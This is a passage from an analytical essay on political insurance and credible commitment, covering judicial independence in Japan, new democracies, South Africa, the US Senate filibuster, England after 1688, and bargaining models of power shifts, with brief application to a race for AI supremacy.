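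Other experts read the Japanese system differently. John Haley, a specialist in Japanese law, held that politicians had long ignored the courts and that the judges who ran them had worked hard to protect their autonomy. Senior judges might also punish a colleague because an opinion was legally eccentric rather than because it was left-wing. Ramseyer and Rasmusen say they examined this possibility in other work and found that the main motive was political.

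Even if they are right, the comparison does not isolate the effect of fearing defeat. They write that politicians might also want independent courts to make their promises to voters and lobbyists believable, and to let citizens sue misbehaving officials. The LDP needed courts for neither purpose, because its senior leaders had safe seats and reputations to protect, and its local organisations handled complaints about officials. All three explanations therefore predict weak courts in Japan, and evidence from one country cannot show which of them is responsible.

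Appointments to the top courts show more directly what politicians expected. American presidents choose fairly young Supreme Court justices because the other party may soon be doing the choosing. The LDP expected to pick its judges' replacements too, so it could appoint people in their early sixties, who had little time to change their views before they had to retire at 70. American presidents respond to the prospect of losing power by trying to keep allies on the bench for as long as possible, which looks more like entrenchment than restraint. The result may still be a court that has members from both parties and that neither party fully controls.

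Japan between the world wars lacked the other condition, lasting competition between parties. Two parties took turns in office during the 1920s, but party government ended in 1932 after naval officers murdered the prime minister. A politician who foresaw this had no reason to count on a court's help after losing. In *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?*, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001) use a theory of alternating parties to explain how this period differed from both postwar Japan and the United States.

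The LDP unexpectedly lost power in 1993 after its factions miscalculated. It had no independent judiciary to protect it, but it seems to have suffered little in the courts, partly because its rivals held power so briefly. Ramseyer (2009) found that the prime ministers from other parties did not appoint Supreme Court justices with different policy preferences.

### Courts in new democracies

A country writing its first democratic constitution offers a better test, because the parties decide the court's powers before they know who will win. Tom Ginsburg, a law professor at the University of Chicago, studied Asian cases in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). A military-backed ruling party and an opposition with two rival leaders negotiated South Korea's 1987 constitution, and none of the three camps could be sure of winning the coming presidential election. They created a Constitutional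 Court that individuals could petition directly, and it became one of the strongest in Asia. In Mongolia, the former Communists dominated the drafting, and parliament could reject the new court's initial rulings on many questions. Taiwan's ruling party also controlled the pace of reform, and judges there gained power more slowly.

In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, Ginsburg also looked for the pattern in Eastern Europe by comparing features of each country's court with the strength of the largest party in its legislature. A dominant party that expects to keep winning should design a weaker court, while several parties of similar size should want a stronger one. But the size of the largest party is a rough guide to what its leaders expected, since several former Communist parties were large but knew they were unpopular.

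France's 1958 constitution created a Constitutional Council that could review laws before they took effect, but only a few senior officeholders could refer a law to it. In 1974, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing extended this right to minority groups of legislators, just after he had beaten the Socialist François Mitterrand by less than two percentage points. Mitterrand won in 1981, and Giscard's allies, now in opposition, could use the right that their own side had created. *Models of Constitutional Review*, by Ginsburg and Versteeg, describes how the Council then restrained the Socialists from carrying out some of their more radical plans. The timing of the 1974 change fits the insurance argument very well, although it does not prove that Giscard was thinking of defeat.

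It is less obvious why a party should go on obeying a court after it wins. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, built a formal model in which competing parties use a court to enforce restraint on each other. The title comes from Robert Bolt's play about Thomas More, who asks where a man would hide if he had cut down every law to get at the Devil and the Devil then turned on him. In Matthew Stephenson's model, support for an independent court lasts only under certain conditions:

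- **Real competition.** A party sure of winning gives up power to the court and gets nothing back.
- **Moderate rulings.** If judges always take one party's side, the other party has nothing to gain from them in opposition.
- **Caution and patience.** A court narrows the swing in policy when governments change. That appeals to a party that dislikes extreme outcomes and cares about elections beyond the next one.

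Stephenson reports that a preliminary test with real data supported these predictions. Unlike the simple inequality, the model also accounts for how the court's own conduct affects whether politicians will keep it. Judges can lose politicians' support by asking too much of whoever is in power.

*Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2014) is the widest test of why countries adopt judicial review, covering 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. Ginsburg and Versteeg used fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at different times, so lasting differences between countries, such as colonial history, cannot explain the result. They also accounted for what other countries were doing, in case governments were copying one another. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drove adoption, and no general evidence that the spread of ideas,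 federalism or imitation did.

This is good evidence about why constitutions contain judicial review, but weaker evidence about whether governments obey it, because a ruler can write a court into the constitution and then ignore it. Nearly three-quarters of constitutions in force provide for such review, according to a later chapter by the same two researchers, and many of those belong to countries that are not democracies.

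Other research disputes the explanation. *Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts* examines 172 countries from 1947 to 2019 and stresses legal institutions and the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that promotes constitutional courts. Both studies could be right, because elections may influence whether a country adopts judicial review, while legal tradition influences whether it assigns that review to a special court.

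Political competition might also be linked to strong courts for reasons other than fear of losing. Boston, Carlson and colleagues, in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, show with a formal model that a closely divided legislature struggles to pass laws, which can leave judges more independent whatever the chance of a change in government. Whittington (2005), in *Interpose Your Friendly Hand*, argues that American leaders have supported active courts because friendly judges could remove obstacles to their programmes. A president whose party is too divided to act may welcome a court that acts instead.

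### What South Africa's last white government bought

South Africa's National Party negotiated when it was already almost certain to lose power. It had governed since 1948 through elections that excluded the Black majority, and for most of that time it did not want a bill of rights. In 1986 its justice minister asked the Law Commission to study one. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released its leader, Nelson Mandela. White people made up less than a sixth of the population, so an election open to everyone would end the party's rule.

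At first the party tried to stay in government whatever the voters decided. Under a plan it published in September 1991, the leaders of the largest parties would have shared the presidency and taken turns as chair, and a second chamber would have given smaller parties extra weight. The party also wanted strong regions, protection for property, and a final constitution that could pass only with a very large majority. The talks broke down in May 1992 over the size of that majority.

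The ANC had its own reasons to accept limits. It had endorsed a bill of rights in 1988, after its members had suffered for decades without one. It also could not simply take over, because the government still controlled the army, the police and the civil service. Joe Slovo, a Communist leader allied with the ANC, argued in 1992 that the movement was not facing a defeated enemy. He proposed "sunset clauses", under which the parties would share power for a fixed number of years and existing officials would have some job and pension security. That November, the ANC's leadership accepted the idea.

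Under the bargain in South Africa's interim constitution of 1993, any party with 5% of the seats could claim places in the cabinet until 1999, and any party with 20% could name a deputy president. An elected assembly would write the final constitution and adopt it by a two-thirds vote, but the text had to comply with 34 principles already agreed, and a new Constitutional Court would decide whether it did. In the election of April 1994 the ANC won about 63% of the vote, too little to adopt a constitution alone. The National Party won about 20%, just enough to make de Klerk a deputy president.

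The court soon enforced the bargain against the ANC, which had a large majority. In September 1996 it refused to approve the first version of the final constitution, in part because the text gave the provinces too little power. The assembly rewrote it, and the court approved the new version in December. The ANC obeyed the court, which was less than two years old, although the party had the votes and popularity to resist.

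*The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance* (Dixon and Ginsburg, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of insurance, which protect a share of power, policies, and the people leaving office. South Africa's National Party wanted all three, and some lasted much longer than others.

The National Party's share of power disappeared first. De Klerk took the party out of the cabinet in June 1996, three years before the sunset clause expired, after the assembly adopted a constitution that did not require power-sharing. The party won only about 7% of the vote in 1999, and it dissolved in 2005.

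The main policy protection, a property clause, did better. It lets the state take land for redistribution but requires just and equitable compensation. In exchange, the left got enforceable rights to things like housing and health care, a trade that Dixon and Ginsburg had earlier described as an insurance swap. In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend the clause to permit expropriation without compensation, but won only 204 of the 267 votes it needed. In January 2025, however, President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a law that lets the state pay nothing in some cases, so the protection now depends on how judges read the clause.

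South Africa's amnesty for individuals was narrower than a general pardon. People who had committed political crimes under apartheid could apply, but they had to disclose fully what they had done. Legal protection can also fail outside the country that grants it. Augusto Pinochet left office in Chile with legal immunity, but British police arrested him in London in 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge.

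The National Party's strongest protection turned out to be South Africa's Constitutional Court, which any party out of power can use. The court has ruled against ANC presidents, most famously against Jacob Zuma in 2016 over public money spent on his private home. The ANC may need the court too, since it lost its majority in 2024 and now governs in coalition.

South Africa complicates the earlier claim that uncertainty makes such bargains possible. There was little doubt about who would win, yet the loser still gained substantial concessions because it controlled an army and a state that the winner wanted to take over intact. That leverage lasted only until the handover, and most of the concessions that benefited the loser alone expired once it was gone.

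### When competition makes courts weaker

*Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence* (2010), by the political scientist Maria Popova, found the opposite of what the insurance argument predicts. Popova compared court cases about who could stand for parliament in Ukraine's 2002 election and Russia's 2003 election. Ukraine's election was much closer, so its government had more reason to worry about losing and, according to the insurance argument, more reason to leave judges alone. But ties to the government affected a candidate's chances in court more in Ukraine than in Russia. Popova's statistical analysis accounted for candidates who may not have sued because they expected a biased judge. Her book *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies* (2012) adds defamation cases against the media and reaches a similar conclusion.

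Her explanation is that a friendly judge is most valuable in a close race. A government heading for an easy victory gains little by having a court disqualify one opponent or bankrupt one newspaper, but a government that might lose could stay in office that way. In the inequality above, c, which is what a government gives up by having an independent court, rises as p approaches a half, and it may rise faster than the value of protection. Her finding is about routine disputes, in which a confident government had little need to interfere. Russian authorities arrested the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky in the same year as the election Popova studied, and few observers thought the courts treated him as an ordinary defendant.

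The stakes of losing were also very high in Ukraine. Yulia Tymoshenko, a former prime minister, narrowly lost the 2010 presidential election and was in prison by the end of the next year. Fear of such treatment should make politicians want strong courts more. Epperly (2012), in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*, argues that the insurance explanation should also apply in non-democracies, where the penalties for losing are often worse. But the same fear makes cheating more attractive, and politicians who expect the next government to control the judges too will find that cheating protects them better.

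Ran Hirschl, another political scientist, accepts that threatened elites often strengthen courts but takes a much less favourable view of their motives. In *Towards Juristocracy* (2004) he studied Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa, and argued that elites who were losing elections moved power to judges likely to share their outlook, a strategy he called hegemonic preservation. In Israel, for example, parliament passed two laws on basic rights in 1992, when the secular establishment that had long run the country was losing ground to religious and other parties. He also found that, in the rulings that followed, courts were more willing to protect people from state interference than to order a fairer distribution of wealth.

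New Zealand fits Hirschl's argument less well than some of his other cases, because its Bill of Rights Act of 1990 does not let judges strike down statutes and so is a poor way to overrule future majorities. But his argument does show a problem with the evidence for insurance. A party that wants fair treatment in opposition and a party that wants to keep control of policy after losing office may both vote for the same court. Observers can tell them apart only later, when the court has to decide whether a rule that protects the party also protects its opponents.

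### The filibuster as a running test

In the United States Senate, 41 senators can use the filibuster to block most bills, because ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. The Constitution does not mention the filibuster, and a simple majority can abolish it at any time or create an exception by voting to reinterpret the rules. Every majority therefore has to choose between passing more laws now and keeping the filibuster to use when it is next in the minority.

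Senate majorities have made several rule exceptions that speed up the confirmation of a president's nominees, and each exception has since helped the opponents of the majority that made it, or soon will.

| Year | Majority | What changed | When that majority ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Democrats | Most nominees could advance by simple majority | January 2015 |
| 2017 | Republicans | Supreme Court nominees could too | January 2021 |
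| 2025 | Republicans | The Senate could confirm lower-ranking nominees in groups | January 2027 |

The people who made these changes had heard the insurance argument. In 2013 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, told Democrats that they would regret the change sooner than they might think. Republicans threatened to extend it to Supreme Court nominees, which did not deter Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, and in 2017 they did so. That year McConnell said he would keep the filibuster for legislation, and 61 senators from both parties signed a letter asking for the same thing. In 2025 Chuck Schumer, by then the Democratic leader, warned Republicans that they would regret their own change. They replied that Democrats were obstructing nominees on an unprecedented scale and that the new procedure resembled one Democrats had proposed in 2023. In May 2025 Republicans had also avoided a filibuster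 by voting to let a fast-track procedure apply to California's vehicle-emission rules, despite the advice of the Senate's parliamentarian.

Senators have protected the filibuster for ordinary legislation much more carefully. Democrats tried to weaken it in January 2022 to pass a voting-rights bill, but failed because two of their members voted with the Republicans. In November 2025, on the 36th day of a government shutdown, President Trump told Republican senators to end the filibuster that afternoon. *Senate Republicans brush off Trump's push to end filibuster* (Mason, Slattery and Morgan, 2025) reported that more of them refused than were needed to keep it.

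Trump tried again in 2026, for the SAVE America Act, a bill requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote. He told House Republicans in March that it would "guarantee the midterms", according to AP's *Thune says Senate to consider voting bill but pushes back on demands* (2026). Democrats said the bill would keep millions of eligible citizens from voting. Trump was therefore asking the Senate to give up its protection for a losing party in exchange for a law that he thought would keep Republicans from losing. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said he didn't have the votes.

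Republican senators kept the filibuster at least partly because they feared being in the minority. In April, KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) reported that some Republicans wanted to keep the leverage for the next time they were in the minority. Democrats had just shown its usefulness by holding up money for immigration enforcement until Republicans agreed to fund the rest of the Department of Homeland Security separately. Senators also had other motives. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, opposed the voting bill itself, and abolishing the filibuster would have forced her colleagues to take responsibility for more of the president's agenda.

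Other Republicans drew the opposite conclusion from the same expectation. Senator Ron Johnson argued during the shutdown that Democrats would end the filibuster as soon as they had a majority, "so we better beat them to the punch". His reasoning is sound if his premise is true, because when r is zero, keeping the rule means giving something up now with no benefit later. A party that expects to lose should then use its power while it can.

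Republicans lost the Senate on 3 November 2026. Democrats gained nine seats and will hold it by 56 to 44 from January, according to Xinhua's *Chuck Schumer re-elected as Senate Democratic leader in closed-door meeting* (2026). On 1 December Schumer said his party would discuss changing or abolishing the filibuster "at great length". Senator Mike Lee called on Republicans to abolish it first, in the month they had left, but Thune still refused. He said Democrats might some day steal the car but "we're not going to hand them the keys", as quoted by the conservative website Twitchy in *John Thune Pleads With Democrats Not to Nuke the Filibuster* (2026). He added that Republicans would be in charge again and would then pass their own agenda by simple majority.

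The 60-vote rule was still in force at the start of December, and Democrats have little reason to hurry to end it. Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). Leaving the rule in place will be harder if they win the presidency in 2028 and keep the Senate. Some already worry about what would follow a rule change. Senator Andy Kim called it a "double-edged sword". Senator John Fetterman campaigned in 2022 for ending the filibuster, but in July, after a year and a half in the minority, he announced that he now wants to keep it (Cole, 2026, *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*).

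The Senate's record supports a modest version of the insurance argument. Expecting to lose power has kept senators from ending the filibuster where that would expose them to their opponents' whole programme, but it did not stop majorities from taking smaller advantages that they wanted badly. Most nominees leave with the president who chose them, while laws can last for generations. That might explain some of the exceptions, but not the one made in 2017 for Supreme Court justices, who can serve for thirty years.

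### Which losses lead to checks

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker (1972) distinguished self-insurance, which reduces the damage from a loss, from self-protection, which makes the loss less likely. A sprinkler limits the damage from a fire, while careful wiring helps prevent one. For a ruling party, an independent court is a form of self-insurance because it limits the harm the party suffers if it loses power. Rigging an election, jailing a rival or passing a law to keep opponents' voters at home is a form of self-protection that harms other people.

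Parties tend to choose a court that can check them when a defeat would be bearable and probably temporary, and they expect judges to remain independent under the next government. France in 1974 fit this description, and defenders of the filibuster see the Senate the same way. A government that faces certain defeat and can no longer change the result may also accept a court if it still has something to trade. This happened in South Africa, where the court was part of the agreement for a peaceful handover.

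Rulers are more likely to cheat to avoid losing when defeat could cost them their freedom or shut them out of power permanently, the outcome is still close enough to influence, and they doubt that any court would protect them afterwards. The prospect of a severe loss can therefore weaken the insurance argument. It makes both a reliable check and cheating more valuable, but only cheating helps if the winner can ignore the judges. Rulers who see no real chance of losing, like Japan's LDP for most of its long reign, have little use for either a check or cheating.

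Losing a contest for lasting supremacy in AI would be a severe loss, and there would be serious doubt about whether any court could restrain the winner. A contender who believed the race was close would be in much the same position as the Ukrainian government in 2002, with strong reason to fear defeat and little reason to trust that a check on the winner would limit the harm.

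## What keeps a self-imposed rule in force after power shifts

A rule that rivals accept while they are evenly matched has to survive a *power shift*, a change in relative strength that gives the stronger side a reason to break an earlier bargain. Hobbes's problem then returns, because a sovereign who can bind himself can also release himself. Each safeguard against this needs another to protect it, since he can abolish a court that the law sets up to stop him, and if a constitution protects the court, he can ignore the constitution.

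In *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, Law (2005) compares a sovereign's attempt to bind himself with the puzzle of whether God can make a stone too heavy for him to lift. If a sovereign is supposed to be able to make any law at any time, there must still be either a law he cannot make or a law he cannot repeal. The puzzle matters in practice because a ruler whom nobody can hold to his word will find it hard to borrow.

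One solution is a *self-enforcing rule*, which each party obeys because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Such a rule needs no higher authority to enforce it, but something must ensure that breaking it would still leave a party worse off after the balance of power changes.

### England after 1688

In 1617 James I of England borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year was up he paid the interest, kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628, after the Crown had cut the rate to 8% on its own authority. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes many breaches of this kind under the Stuart kings. The Crown sold monopolies in established trades and dismissed chief justices who ruled against it. In 1640 it seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower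 of London for safety.

North and Weingast accept that rulers often keep their promises to protect their reputation, since a king who repays his debts can borrow again. But this incentive can fail when a ruler finds other lenders. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. It can also fail when a ruler fears for his survival, because a king who may lose his throne in this year's war cares little about his credit in ten years' time. Rulers have often broken their promises during major wars.

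In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Dutch leader William of Orange invaded England with the support of prominent English politicians, and James II fled. Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary on new terms. The king now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and could no longer dismiss judges at will.

North and Weingast give two reasons why this settlement was self-enforcing. Parliament's side had already removed two kings, Charles I and James II, so a threat to remove another was believable. The new king also gained from the bargain, because Parliament voted enough money for him to fight a major war against France.

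The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national output to around 40%. By 1720 it was £54 million. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. A borrower who suddenly wants much more money would normally have to pay a higher rate, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as far less likely to cheat them.

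Members of Parliament had no nobler motives than the king, so they might have started seizing property themselves. North and Weingast argue that this had become difficult because the Crown, Parliament and the courts would all have had to cooperate. Parliament had also dismantled the royal institutions for overriding property rights in 1641, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding them.

Law is less satisfied with this answer because he thinks 1688 only moved Hobbes's problem from the Crown to Parliament, which can repeal anything it has passed. He wrote in 2005 that British courts would almost certainly accept a statute taking the country out of the European Union, whatever earlier parliaments had promised, and the United Kingdom did leave in 2020. David Stasavage, a political scientist, argued in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (2002) that spreading vetoes among several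 bodies makes a promise more believable only with certain party interests and coalitions. On that view, lenders were safe in eighteenth-century England partly because people who shared their interests had a lot of influence in Parliament.

### Whether the lenders were convinced

The evidence from interest rates has drawn the most criticism. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. The rates moved together with those in Holland, which suggests that some of the later fall had little to do with English institutions. Britain also paid interest rates no lower than those of European countries with weaker property protection. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms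 in the short run.

In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) defends a narrower version of the original claim. He argues that interest rates are a poor measure of trust because charging a higher rate to a king who might not repay increases his temptation to default. Lenders do better to lend him less money for a shorter time. As trust grows, loans should therefore become larger and longer before interest rates fall, and they did. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, £1.2 million of it by 1695, and nearly £30 million by 1715. The cost of that debt fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699.

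Gary Cox also disagrees about what restrained the king. Earlier monarchs had received much of their tax income for life, but Parliament gave William the customs revenue for six months, then another six months, and then for terms of one, four and five years. Cox estimates that the income Parliament could cut off, discounted for the delay before it could do so, was worth 7% of James II's annual revenue and 69% of William's. He doubts that the threat to depose the king mattered much, since a revolution is dangerous for everyone. Even cutting off the king's money could mean losing a war. Over time Parliament began forcing out ministers who had advised the king badly, a more believable threat because Parliament could carry it out with less risk.

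Parliament also gained control over new borrowing, which Cox thinks was worth more than a right to forbid default. Forbidding default can't supply the missing money when the taxes set aside for a loan fall short, but Parliament could refuse the loan at the start and keep the king from making promises he wouldn't be able to pay for.

The evidence for 1688 as a turning point is therefore stronger for how much the government could borrow than for the interest rates it paid. War also increased its demand for loans, though Cox finds that Parliament's involvement in borrowing remained high after the war ended. The slow fall in interest rates is discouraging for actors that bind themselves to gain trust, because a new ruler or company may have to keep its promise for many years before it gets the full reward, while the promise restricts it immediately.

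### How rules take root

Levinson finds that scholars explain how a parliament, a court or a central bank holds a government to its word, but usually take for granted that the government will leave those bodies alone. He brings together several reasons why it might leave them alone.

People who need a settled way of making decisions may prefer a rule they dislike to no rule. A party that loses an election may accept the result because fighting over it would harm the party more than a few years out of office. It may also expect to win later and want its opponents to accept that result in turn.

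Other protections grow with time. Political parties organise around a voting system and would have to reorganise if it changed. Lawyers and lobbyists acquire skills and contacts that are useful only under the existing rules. Rules can also create groups that defend them, since people who have gained the vote will not vote to lose it, and neither will the politicians they elect. A rule may also weaken its opponents. After the United States deregulated its airlines, the industry became less united and so less able to restore the old cartel. Eventually people may be so used to a rule that they no longer think of it as something they could change.

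Levinson discusses two American laws that fared differently. In 1801 the Federalist Party, which had just lost power, reorganised the courts and filled new judgeships with its allies. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans promptly repealed the law and began impeaching Federalist judges. In 1946 Democrats in Congress who expected to lose the presidency passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which made it harder for government agencies to depart from existing policy. The Act is still in force eighty years later. Anyone with a grievance against an agency can use the Act's procedures, whichever party is in office, whereas the 1801 judgeships mainly helped the Federalists.

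Levinson suggests that rules about who decides tend to outlast rules about what they decide. A voting procedure affects hundreds of later decisions, so few people can tell whether a different one would serve them better overall. A tax or subsidy has obvious losers who will try to repeal it.

Most of these protections take years to develop. If a government adopted a check on AI only a year or two before the power shift it was meant to survive, hardly anyone would have built a career around the check or grown used to it. The check would have to depend on whatever deterred violations from the first day.

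### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Immediate resistance is one such cost, but people have to resist together. In Barry Weingast's model, from *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), a ruler faces two groups of citizens and loses power only if both oppose him at once.

Suppose each group loses 3 units from an abuse and 1 from resisting (the numbers are only illustrative). If both resist, the abuse fails and each loses 1. A group that resists alone loses 4, because the abuse happens anyway. Each group should therefore resist if it expects the other to and submit if it doesn't, so both could submit even if they hate what the ruler is doing.

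A ruler can abuse one group and share the proceeds with the other, which then has no immediate reason to help the victims. The favoured group might still help if it expects to be next, but it first has to see the abuse as a breach of a rule that protects both groups. People with different interests usually disagree about what a ruler may do, so the groups will not arrive at a shared rule on their own. A written constitution can provide one by naming in advance the acts that everyone should treat as a breach.

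England fits the model well. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to towns that elected members of Parliament and used them to shut out the opposition Whigs. Those towns then elected 104 members, only one of them a Whig, according to North and Weingast. The Tories, who supported the king, had little reason to object until James II turned on them too. The two parties then joined forces against him, and the resulting settlement set written limits on future kings.

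One especially useful clause of the settlement barred the king from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Cox points out that a king who wanted to crush Parliament by force would therefore have to break the law early, when he began raising troops, giving his opponents time to organise. A ban on tyranny would have been much less help, because people would have argued over whether tyranny had begun until it was too late to stop it.

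Agreement on a rule does not keep it in force if the ruler can do without the people who agree. North and Weingast think the English opposition would probably have failed in the 1640s if the king had possessed a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did.

### When later retaliation is enough

Even without public protest, a party in power may keep a rule because it will want the same protection later. The following simple model illustrates how strong that reason is. In each period, a party is out of power with probability q. If nobody follows the rule, the party gains g whenever it is in power and loses L whenever it is out of power, compared with a world in which everyone follows it. The party values the next period at a fraction d of the present one. If the party ever breaks the rule, its opponents stop following it too, and nobody restores it.

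A party that breaks the rule gains g at once. In each later period it can expect (1 − q)g from its turns in power, less qL from its turns in opposition. The sum of all those later periods, discounted to the present, is d/(1 − d) times that amount. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

g + [d/(1 − d)] × [(1 − q)g − qL] ≤ 0

which simplifies to

g/L ≤ dq/(1 − dq)

The left side compares the loss the rule imposes on the party in office with the loss it prevents for the party in opposition. The limits below are for a party that values each period at 0.9 times the previous one.

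| Chance of being out of power | Highest g/L at which the party keeps the rule | Smallest loss per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 55 |

A party that is equally likely to be in or out of power will keep any rule that protects it in opposition slightly more than it restricts it in office. If the party has only a 2% chance of being out of power, the rule has to protect it 55 times as much as it restricts it.

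Patience helps less than one might expect. A party that cared about the distant future as much as the present would still refuse any rule with a ratio above 0.11 if it had a 10% chance of being out of power. Impatience has a larger effect. With a 50% chance of being out of power, a party that values the next period half as much as the present would accept a ratio of at most 0.33 instead of 0.82, which is why promises are in danger when a ruler fears for his survival.

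A self-imposed rule lasts only if both sides find it worth keeping. If one of two parties is out of power 10% of the time, the other is out 90% of the time and would accept almost any restriction. The weaker party's support is not enough to keep the rule in force, because the dominant party has the most chances to break it and the least reason to keep it. Japan's long-ruling party held this dominant position for decades.

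Published models of alternating power are more flexible than the one above. In *The Dynamics of Political Compromise* (2000), Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul let two parties divide a fixed sum in every period, with the ruling party free to take it all. Compromise again survives because a party that takes everything now can expect the other to do the same later, but the shares can change. When one party becomes strong enough to be tempted to take everything, the other can accept a smaller share to preserve the compromise. An adjustable rule may survive shifts in power that would break an all-or-nothing rule, although it gives the weaker side steadily less protection.

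*Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (2011), by Daron Acemoglu, Mikhail Golosov and Aleh Tsyvinski, studies a more detailed model in which people also decide how much to work. It finds that efficient compromises are easier to sustain when the group in power changes more often. This agrees with the table and goes against the common belief that a stable ruling group governs best. My simple model chooses who holds power independently each period, but real incumbents tend to stay, so a ruling party may expect a long wait before it needs protection.

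### When the breach keeps its maker in power

Breaking many important rules also changes the party's chance of losing office, an effect not considered so far. The new town charters of the 1680s hurt the king's opponents and also removed them from Parliament. Levinson recounts a claim that James Michael Curley, a four-term mayor of Boston in the first half of the twentieth century, used hostile speeches and harsh taxes to make his richer opponents leave the city. The voters who remained were more likely to re-elect him.

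Suppose that a breach lowers the party's chance of being out of power from q to a smaller number, r. Retaliation can hurt the party only when it is out of power, so the condition becomes

g/L ≤ dr/(1 − dr)

The formula no longer includes the original chance of losing. A party that has a 50% chance of losing power today, but could cut it to 2% by breaking the rule, will behave like a party that is already safe. Its limit falls from 0.82 to 0.02. If breaking the rule would guarantee that it keeps power, the limit is zero, and any gain is enough for it to break the rule.

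Even this overstates the rule's strength, because it ignores the value of being in power. If each period in power is worth as much to the party as the gain from breaking the rule, the loss it risks in opposition must be about 79 times that gain to deter a breach, compared with 1.2 times for an ordinary rule at the same odds.

Rules against entrenchment are the hardest to sustain through fear of retaliation. A ban on cancelling elections protects every other rule, but anyone who succeeds in cancelling an election also removes the chance to punish them for it. Such a ban needs people who can recognise the first steps of a violation and will act before it succeeds. The restriction on peacetime armies was useful because it helped people do this.

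The same test applies to the promises in Moorhouse's race for superintelligence. Suppose the winner receives 10,000 new units every period, both sides value them by their logarithm as before, and d is 0.9. A winner who has promised the loser 10% gives up very little by sharing, but would lose a great deal if the positions were reversed and it received nothing. It would keep the promise if it had at least a 1.7% chance per period of being the loser. For an even split, that chance would have to be about 8.4%. A modest promise is therefore much easier to sustain, but a winner with a decisive strategic advantage has no chance of becoming the loser, and so no selfish reason to share even 1%.

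### Promises from a side that is about to grow stronger

The side that is losing power can often see this coming. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed how that can lead to war. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division would nearly always leave both better off. One reason they may fail to agree on it is that the side that expects to grow stronger cannot commit itself to honoring the agreement later. A declining state may attack even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once the rival has grown.

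The rising state may be sincere in offering a guarantee. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a destructive war, but both know that the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains when an expected shift in power leads to war. The temporarily stronger side can use its power now to secure a payoff, so the weaker side has to promise it at least as much to prevent that. If the shift is large and fast enough, the weaker side will want to break its promise once it has gained power, so the stronger side will act first.

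The condition is easiest to see in a case where the whole shift happens in one step. Let T be the value of everything the two sides could share in peace. Let A be what the declining side can secure by fighting today, and B what the rising side will be able to secure by fighting next year. Bargaining fails if

A > T − dB

The right side is the most the rising state can credibly offer, because it can give up everything this year but will insist on at least B from next year on.

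In an invented example, two states share 100 units a year and value each year at 0.9 of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 1,000. A war would permanently decide which state gets the stream and would destroy a tenth of its value, leaving 900 to the winner. The declining state would have an 80% chance of winning a war today, which makes war worth 720 to it and 180 to the rising state. Next year the rising state would have a 70% chance of winning, which would make war worth 630 to it.

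A peaceful split of 750 to 250 would be better for both states than war, but the rising state cannot deliver it. It can hand over all 100 units this year. After that it will want at least 630 out of 1,000, which leaves no more than 370 for the declining state, or 333 at today's value. Its best believable offer is therefore 433. The declining state can get 720 by fighting, so it fights, and the war destroys 100 units they could have shared.

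In this example, a slow enough shift would preserve peace. If the same shift took five years in equal steps, the best believable offer would rise to about 628, which is still too little. Over ten years, it would rise to about 761, which is enough to keep the peace throughout. The rising state would make its strongest demands later, and until then it could keep handing over most of the total. A bargain would also be possible under the sudden shift if war destroyed about 30% of the total instead of 10%.

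Powell finds the same mechanism in conflicts over things that confer power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Whoever gives up high ground is weaker in the next negotiation, so a small concession can lead to much larger ones. In 2014, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added that large shifts in power usually follow from a decision, such as building nuclear weapons, which a rival can deter by threatening to attack. They argue that the danger of war is greatest when the rival cannot tell whether the other side has made that decision.

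Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) applies the problem to domestic politics. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient result, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. A ruler whose policies keep a country poor should then be able to sell his power, because better policies would make citizens rich enough to pay him more than he gives up. Acemoglu objects that nobody can enforce the sale. If the ruler keeps his power, he can take the money and continue the same policies, and if he gives up his power, the new rulers can stop paying him. He may therefore stay in power and leave everyone poorer than they could be.

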